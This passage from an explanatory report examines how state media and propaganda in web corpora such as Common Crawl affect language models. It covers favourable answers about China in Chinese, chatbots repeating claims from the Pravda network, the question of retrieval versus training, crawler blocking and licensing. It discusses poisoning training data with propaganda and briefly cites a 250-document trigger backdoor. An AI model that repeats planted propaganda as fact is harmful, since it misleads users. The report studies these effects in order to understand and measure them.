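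The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares some characters, and therefore tokens, with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from state news in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

To test this prediction, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell the original language. The judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

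With a language model as judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The same pattern appeared with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers changed only the language of the question, so the language caused the difference. They did not vary the companies' training data, so attributing the difference to state media is an inference. Chinese writers might describe their country more favourably without direction from the state. Post-training might work differently in the two languages, or a model might adapt its answer to the reader it expects.

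If government control of the media does cause the favourable answers, it may do so through censorship rather than scripted articles. Censorship removes criticism, and a model trained on little criticism in Chinese could give favourable answers without any scripted articles in its training data. The training experiment tested only the effect of adding text, not of removing it.

### Thirty-seven countries

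Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so that local media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language.

The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers differed little, or the local one was slightly less favourable.

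This result is correlational. The trend did not hold for questions about the United States and China instead, which suggests that it is not just a matter of some languages producing kinder answers about any government. Results were also similar with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. But countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing about their politics exists online in any language. With only 37 countries, it is hard to adjust for many such differences.

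### The check on newer models

The main experiments ran between 2023 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models. The team repeated several of the tests on newer models for the paper's companion website.

The page *Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro (59 per cent) because its English answers were already strongly favourable, so a small gap between languages is not evidence that a model is neutral.

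The site's *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable local-language answers where the press is less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* shows the pattern for GPT-5.5 and reports that its findings "hold steady". Unlike the original tests, the newer ones leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions in the Chinese and English test, so its result covers a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

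*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Part of the increase may come from the method. The newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring program searched the whole answer for the best match, so a longer answer had more chances to match.

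### State media in other languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), shows how much state media filtered web data contains more generally. The researchers searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for pages from state outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection.

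"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT. The table shows the share of all pages in a language that came from either kind.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
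| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets therefore supplied about 10 per cent of the Uyghur pages (0.178 × 0.585). Some of these outlets may not be Chinese, because the database that Li and colleagues used also classes the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled.

Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora, but they also used different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies on other sites. If copying is as common in other languages, counting by site greatly understates how much state text a corpus contains.

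The Uyghur figure shows that a large amount of state text passed through one developer's filters. Li and colleagues did not train any models on these articles, and the figure is not evidence that models repeat them.

### The Pravda network and ten chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

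Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 per cent of responses, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in 18.22 per cent, according to Gizmodo.

Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources. Their links to particular articles suggest that they had searched the web, and NewsGuard's own summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". Many reports nevertheless treated NewsGuard's findings as evidence of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that models will learn their claims in training.

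### The case for retrieval

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, argues that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds little else. A data void is a subject that reliable sources hardly cover. If a propaganda site invents a story and no newspaper mentions it, a search for the story will mostly return propaganda.

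Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from computers in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. The Pravda citations all came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad questions that news organisations have covered at length, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

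Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. But they asked different questions, so the gap between NewsGuard's 33 per cent and their 5 per cent does not show that NewsGuard counted wrongly.

The citations are good evidence that the chatbots retrieved the propaganda, but the fact that they failed mainly on narrow questions is not evidence against their having learned it in training. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions. But obscure subjects are the easiest targets for planted text, so both explanations predict failures mainly on narrow questions.

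Most of the false answers also remain unexplained. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, or 13.5 per cent of its own 104 answers, but it never cited a Pravda site. The claims may have come from other websites or from its training data, or it may have guessed. Citing Pravda and supporting its claims seem to be partly separate problems.

In a later, informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called two of NewsGuard's stories false and linked to fact-checks. This is consistent with the data void explanation, because fact-checkers' articles may have filled the void, but the companies could also have changed their chatbots in the meantime.

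Retrieval can change answers without any new training. Li and colleagues asked four models who owned disputed territories and gave the models articles from the claimants' state media. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, and the shift was largest when the articles were in English. State media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and more in only 2. The researchers controlled which articles the models received, so this evidence is causal, but none of the models was newer than GPT-4o's generation.

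### How to tell retrieval from training

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot the same questions with search turned off. If it stops repeating a false story, the story came from retrieval. If it still repeats the story, it either learned it in training or guessed.

Guessing is a serious problem with yes-or-no questions. One false story identified by NewsGuard claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spent 14.2 million euros of military aid on a retreat that Hitler had used. If a question included all these details, a model could wrongly answer "yes" by chance. If the question left out the price and the model gave it without searching, the story must have been in its training data.

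Dates can also help show where a model found a story. If the story first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model could only have found it by searching. Some of the stories NewsGuard used were from as late as February 2025, after GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023.

Alyukov and colleagues used the public versions of the chatbots, which were all connected to search engines, so they could not tell whether propaganda in the answers came from training data or from search results. Even clear evidence that it came from training data would not identify the archive as the source.

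### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single snapshot of 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it.

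The low count in November 2024 is strong evidence that archived copies of the English site did not cause the answers NewsGuard collected a few months later. Some of the Russian sources that Pravda republishes were in the archive by then, and other sites in the network may have been too. Models could have learned the older stories from those.

DFRLab also tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had memorised by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it reproduced the rest. As a base model, it had no post-training that could hide what it had learned. But its training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not use it to test how well models memorise Pravda.

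DFRLab reports that a Meta model reproduced, almost verbatim, an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. The model's output shows that Meta's training data contained the text, which plausibly came from the repeated copies in the archive. But Meta also has its own crawler, and other sites may have copied the article, so the test does not establish how the text got into the training data.

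DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, and expects the Pravda pages to skew future models. The RT result supports the first claim only by showing that a model memorised one piece of propaganda. Nobody checked whether this changed the model's answers about Ukraine. The prediction about Pravda is based partly on the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but in that finding "compromise" meant that the model produced gibberish after a rare trigger.

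Two other campaigns had less success. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, but the model did not reproduce any of the articles DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed them, or they may have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to memorise.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, runs news sites whose articles appear only when a browser runs the page's code, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles. Common Crawl did capture press releases that Glassbridge sites had published as ordinary text, and the model reproduced one almost word for word.

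The table shows how far researchers have followed each kind of text.

| Text | In Common Crawl | In a training corpus | Memorised | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-coordinated articles | Yes | Yes, in CulturaX | Yes, phrases in commercial models | Shown by experiment in Llama 2; inferred in commercial models |
| State media in 114 languages | Yes | Yes, in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | Not tested | Shown for retrieval only |
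| RT article on laboratories | Yes, at least 17 times | Yes, in Meta's, by an unknown route | Yes, in Llama 3.1 405B | Not tested |
| Pravda's English site | Yes, about 40,000 pages | Not established | Not testable with Llama 3.1 | Chatbots repeated its claims, probably through retrieval |
| Doppelgänger's site | Yes, nearly 10,000 pages | Not established | No sign in Llama 3.1 | Not tested |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages without the articles | Not established | No sign in Llama 3.1 | Not tested |

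A model can absorb an article's point of view without memorising its wording. The columns are therefore separate kinds of evidence, and a text may still affect a model's answers even if the model does not reproduce it.

### Whether separate crawls would have found the same pages

Separate crawlers would almost certainly have collected the Chinese state text. It appears on millions of pages, mostly outside official sites, and state outlets often make their articles free to read. Developers running their own crawlers would also struggle to find enough other Uyghur text to make state media a small part of their corpora.

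Pravda's English site publishes a sitemap, a directory of page addresses that crawlers can follow, and DFRLab believes this partly explains how so many of its pages entered the archive. A private crawler could use the same sitemap, although it might take more or fewer pages depending on how it ranked the site. A developer that blocked the whole Pravda network could still take in some of its claims from Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an earlier DFRLab investigation, found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda pages as sources.

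A private crawl might contain more Glassbridge propaganda than the archive does, because a crawler that ran the pages' code could save the articles that Common Crawl missed.

The archive's lack of independent reporting may matter more than the propaganda it contains. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. This rise mainly reflects the decline of independent outlets. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of the total, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.013 per cent.

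Part of the change comes from how outlets were classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classifications to every year, and the database had only just reclassified the American foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. But the number of independent pages also fell several-fold from late 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers starting to refuse web crawlers. A developer with its own access to those publishers could partly make up for this loss.

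## Private crawls, licensed content and other sources

A publisher that refuses Common Crawl access can still sell its articles to an AI company, and a company with its own crawler can visit sites the archive misses. These private sources give developers different pages, but they probably make less difference to the facts in a corpus, since much of the extra text repeats what is on pages anyone may crawl.

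### The developers' own crawlers

OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, to collect pages for ChatGPT's search results. A site owner can block either one. If a site allows both, OpenAI may visit a page once and use the copy for both purposes. Anthropic also uses separate bots to gather training data (ClaudeBot), crawl pages for search, and fetch pages at a user's request. Anthropic states that its crawlers obey robots.txt and do not try to get past CAPTCHAs.

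Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, also indexes pages for Meta's products, so a site that blocks it opts out of both uses. According to Fortune (2024), Meta disclosed the crawler in July 2024 by updating a website for developers, without announcing it. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Meta-ExternalAgent's share of crawler traffic rose from 0.9 per cent that month to 7.5 per cent a year later.

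Google has no separate crawler for training. It fetches pages with its existing crawlers, and site owners can disallow the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of the training of future Gemini models. Sites that do this stay in Google Search, so Google may hold a copy of a page for search that it has agreed not to train on.

The best public measurements of these crawlers come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web and sells tools for blocking crawlers. Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that crawlers collecting only training data made 52 per cent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Crawlers that combine training with search or other uses made over 36 per cent.

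The share for training has since fallen, to 44.0 per cent in September (SEOmator, *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, 2026) and 43.6 per cent in October (SEOmator, *AI Bot Traffic by Country*, 2026). Comparisons over time are approximate because Cloudflare changed how it classifies crawlers twice in three months (TechnologyChecker, *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026).

A crawler can request the same page many times, so its share of requests does not measure how much of the web it covers. Cloudflare data reported by Search Engine Journal provide a better measure, the share of sampled web pages that each crawler reached in October and November 2025.

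| Crawler | Share of AI crawlers' requests, third quarter of 2025 | Same, third quarter of 2026 | Share of sampled pages reached, October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 42% | 24% | 11.6% |
| GPTBot | 12% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 12% | 8% | 2.6% |
| ClaudeBot | 10% | 13% | 2.4% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 8% | 13% | 2.4% |

Googlebot reached more than three times as many pages as GPTBot. Weiss and colleagues put Google's advantage over leading AI companies at about two to one but do not explain how they measured it. By either figure, Google can draw on many pages that its rivals' crawlers have not recently visited.

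### What a separate crawl can change

A developer with its own crawler can visit a news site every hour instead of waiting for the next Common Crawl snapshot. It can take every page of a small site where Common Crawl takes a few, run the code on pages that look empty without it, and choose sites by something other than how many domains link to them. If the historian corrected the canal's date on a Monday, a private crawler could have the new page by Tuesday, while Common Crawl might not return for months.

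No crawler can collect a page that nobody has written or that its owner keeps closed. A new private crawl also cannot collect text that is no longer available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu that Common Crawl had collected before 2024. More than 20 per cent of the tokens came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. A company that began crawling in 2025 and faced the same bans could not collect that text itself, but could still download it in an old Common Crawl snapshot.

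To measure how much a private crawl overlaps with Common Crawl, researchers would need a list of the addresses in each. Common Crawl publishes its list, but according to PPC Land, no major operator reports which individual pages it took for training.

Cloudflare's figures set an upper limit on how much some private crawls overlap. They show ClaudeBot reaching 2.4 per cent of the sampled pages and GPTBot 3.6 per cent, so ClaudeBot missed at least a third of GPTBot's pages, even if GPTBot also reached every page that ClaudeBot did. By the same reasoning, GPTBot missed at least 69 per cent of Googlebot's pages. The true differences could be much larger, because the figures set no lower limit on the overlap. The figures also cover only two months, and a crawler may have collected the missing pages earlier.

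### Four ways to count overlap

Two corpora can be entirely separate by one measure and nearly identical by another. Suppose one developer takes 100 pages about a canal from Common Crawl and another collects 100 with its own crawler. Thirty pages have the same address in both corpora, and another 20 in each are copies of the same articles on different sites. The other 50 differ in wording, but 95 of the 100 pages in each corpus date the canal to 1832.

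| What the two corpora might share | Overlap in this example |
|---|---|
| The archive | None |
| Addresses | 30% |
| Text | 50% |
| The claim that the canal opened in 1832 | 95% of pages in each |

The second developer could truthfully say that it had not used Common Crawl, and its model would still learn the wrong year.

Two crawls can share more text than web addresses in other cases too. Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state wording in CulturaX outside known government and news sites, so two crawlers could visit quite different Chinese sites and still collect much of it.

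Facts are harder to count than web addresses or passages, because a program must recognise the same claim in different words. They also matter most for measuring what knowledge and mistakes models share.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Site owners can make developers' corpora more alike by blocking every crawler, or less alike by blocking only some. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined robots.txt files on the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6 per cent completely banned GPTBot, 9.5 per cent Common Crawl's crawler, 9.1 per cent ClaudeBot and 8.9 per cent Google-Extended.

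These rates are similar, but they do not show whether the same sites refused all four. Only 55.6 per cent of the sites had a robots.txt file, and 64.1 per cent of those files contained only general rules for all crawlers. About 80 per cent of the sites (0.444 + 0.556 × 0.641) therefore gave every crawler the same instructions or none, so every developer that obeys robots.txt can crawl the same pages on those sites.

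Sites that refuse crawlers matter more than their number suggests, because popular sites refuse more often. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2 per cent barred GPTBot. In a sample of 4,242 robots.txt files from September 2026, TechnologyChecker looked at rules written for particular crawlers and counted 2.6 that blocked Common Crawl's crawler for every one that admitted it. The ratio was 1.6 for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so private crawlers may be able to reach some sites that the archive cannot.

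Two changes are making sites more likely to treat all training crawlers the same way. Since mid-2025, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers from new sites on its network unless the owner decides otherwise. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to recognise a general signal with which a site can refuse all AI training without naming any crawler. Google wrote in its *Changelog* the same day that it intended to support a shared signal of this kind. If many sites adopt it, every developer that respects it will have the same gaps in its training data. Anthropic will still follow a rule that names ClaudeBot over the general signal, so a site can admit Anthropic while refusing other developers.

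### Which news remains open

News sites bar crawlers far more often than most websites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning, and found that 34.2 per cent barred GPTBot. The rate varied widely with the ratings.

| Outlet's rating | Share that barred GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
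| Low accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

A crawler that obeys sites' restrictions will therefore collect unreliable news more easily than reliable news. The researchers found a similar pattern in a separate set of 15,200 websites, which they classified by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5 per cent barred GPTBot, compared with about 7 per cent of sites with a strongly partisan audience. The results for Common Crawl's crawler were similar. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, about 3 per cent of each group barred Common Crawl's crawler.

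Any effect of blocking on training data is less certain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb and found that the share of tokens from highly accurate news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent. The second share is presumably of text from sites with an audience rating, as most sites have none. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused either change. In their discussion, they also report much larger increases, of 54.6 per cent for left-wing sites and 43.5 per cent for right-wing ones, but do not reconcile these with the earlier figures.

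The word "partisan" is misleading here too, because the rating describes a site's audience and not its content. The word pairs most typical of the left-wing sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the main American funder of medical research, while those most typical of the right-wing sites include "Jesus" with "God". Universities and churches probably account for some of the text labelled partisan.

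The researchers found that the share of FineWeb that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would accept as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. The loss seems to be mainly in news, where one outlet's report may be the first, and sometimes the only, source of a fact.

### Publishers against the archives

According to Tobitt, Digital Content Next, a trade body for major American publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal letter in June 2026 demanding that it stop collecting and sharing members' protected articles and remove those already in its archive. The trade body argued that copyright law does not require owners to opt out. It also accused Common Crawl of telling publishers that it was complying with their requests and later citing cost and technical difficulty as reasons it had not.

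Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter. He had answered similar accusations after *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that the archive still held articles from the *New York Times* and Danish publishers, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove the *Times* articles. Skrenta denied lying to publishers and denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls. He said that Common Crawl promptly starts a removal process when a publisher asks, but had never claimed that the work was instant or complete.

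Deletion would affect developers unequally. Those who had already downloaded the snapshots, or a filtered version such as C4, would keep their copies unless a court or an agreement required their deletion. A new developer would have to buy the articles or do without them. Removing text from the archive could therefore make old and new corpora less alike.

News publishers are also blocking the Internet Archive, a separate nonprofit whose Wayback Machine stores old versions of web pages. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* counted 382 news sites that barred at least one crawler linked to the organisation in May 2026, up from 241 in January, though part of the increase came from a wider search. Of the 382, 342 were local and 93 per cent were American. Publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the Wayback Machine, but none has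 confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. The Internet Archive limits bulk downloads and permits use only for scholarship and research.

These blocks may have little effect on AI companies' corpora, but they weaken one of the few large web collections that researchers can compare with Common Crawl, as they could using Dolezal and colleagues' results on machine-written text. Publishers can also be selective about which crawlers they block. *The Baltimore Banner* blocks the Internet Archive but admits crawlers used by ChatGPT and Claude, because it wants chatbots to link to its own site rather than to an archived copy.

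### Licences and exclusivity

A licence makes one developer's corpus different only if its rivals do not have the same text. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but do not list them or say how many are exclusive.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, six newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular AI crawlers: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. All of the newspapers' publishers except *Bild*'s are also on Common Crawl's opt-out register, so OpenAI could collect new articles that should not appear in future snapshots.

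This does not prove that OpenAI's access was exclusive. A publisher can block another company's crawler and still send that company articles directly, and it can sign another deal later. Some agreements may cover only retrieval, so a chatbot can quote an article in its answers but its developer cannot train on it.

The best-known deals for forum posts are not exclusive. In 2024, Google and OpenAI each signed agreements with both Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These deals give two rivals some of the same text, as a shared archive would. Stack Overflow's posts are also available without a deal, because the Stack Exchange network, which the site belongs to, publishes its users' questions and answers under an open licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, included them in a free corpus without having to pay. A paid agreement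 can still provide newer posts or more convenient access.

Even an exclusive licence may change few of a model's answers. If 400 web pages wrongly date a canal to 1832 and a developer buys one article with the right year, that article is one of 401 documents giving a date. Including it seven times, as Dolma 3's developers did with their best pages, would raise its share to only 1.7 per cent. The developer would have to give the article much more weight or teach the model the correct date in post-training. A licence is more valuable for a subject that no open page covers, such as an old court case reported only in a local newspaper's archive, because a single article could supply everything the model learns about it.

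### Material that only one company holds

Companies with large social networks or video sites have text that rivals cannot easily buy or crawl. Meta owns Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl from most of its pages, and Google owns YouTube. If speakers of a dialect write to one another on Facebook but have few websites, Meta could have thousands of examples of the dialect where Common Crawl has none. Of all the alternatives to Common Crawl, such posts are the most likely to fill a gap for one developer that remains for the others.

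Posts and videos do not always contain new information, since people copy articles into posts and read them aloud in videos. Outsiders can also use some of this material. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed more than 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos, totaling over 470,000 hours, and *Common Corpus* includes transcripts of about 2 million. Google can draw on many more YouTube videos, including those whose makers reserve their rights.

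Conversations with a chatbot are private in a similar way, and OpenAI's documents list material from users among its training sources. But they can also contain web pages. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User program fetches a page when somebody asks about it, and the company warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to such visits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that text from a site that bars GPTBot could therefore enter a user's conversation and, unless the developer filters it out, end up in the training data. Two companies could each acquire the same article this way without crawling it for training.

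### Training without a general web crawl

Two open projects have tested how far developers can get with public domain or openly licensed text. Neither uses ordinary web pages as its main source.

| | Common Corpus | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes |
| Main sources | Old books and newspapers, government documents, science, code | Science, government and legal documents, code, old books, forums |
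| Language | 48% English, 14% French, many others | Mainly English |
| Pages from Common Crawl | No general crawl | Openly licensed pages from 52 snapshots |
| Largest model trained only on it | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |

The Common Pile includes text from the archive, found by searching the snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence. The 1,000 sites that supplied the most text were then checked, and only those that were openly licensed throughout were kept.

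Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens from this collection. On more than half of their tests, it beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as Meta's first Llama. It did especially well on exam questions and computer code. It was weak on tests of everyday situations, such as choosing how to do a practical task or what is likely to happen next.

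A smaller experiment compared the corpora more fairly by training models of the same design, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from a single corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, which comes entirely from Common Crawl, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model beat it on two sets of exam questions but did significantly worse on three tests of everyday knowledge. The Common Pile model also beat the Common Corpus model on every test, though all the tests were in English and Common Corpus has much less English text.

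Kandpal and colleagues link the weakness on one of the everyday tests to the Common Pile's shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. A general web crawl may therefore contribute more to a model's practical common sense than to its academic knowledge, much of which is also in papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. The Common Pile includes some data written as test tasks, but removing it made little difference to most results.

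Neither collection is large enough for a leading model. *Common Corpus* notes that recent models have trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and that its own 2 trillion are enough only for models of limited size. To train a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, which probably made the training less effective. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is slightly larger than Comma and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. Common Corpus has little text in languages such as Swahili and Wolof, so using sources outside the web does not by itself fill the gaps in web data.

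Even Common Corpus has an indirect link to web text. Its scanned books and newspapers contain many misread characters, and its makers corrected some of them with a program built on Meta's Llama 3. On badly damaged pages, the program may rewrite the text instead of correcting it, and could add phrases or facts that Llama learned elsewhere. The Common Pile's makers avoided text written by language models.

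These experiments measured accuracy, not whether models trained on open collections make different mistakes from those trained on the web. Kandpal and colleagues have released Comma, so others could check how often it chooses the same wrong answers as a web-trained model of the same size. Its corpus includes pages from Common Crawl, which would complicate the result. The models trained only on Common Corpus avoid that problem but are small, and would probably memorise few of the rare errors that could point to a shared archive.
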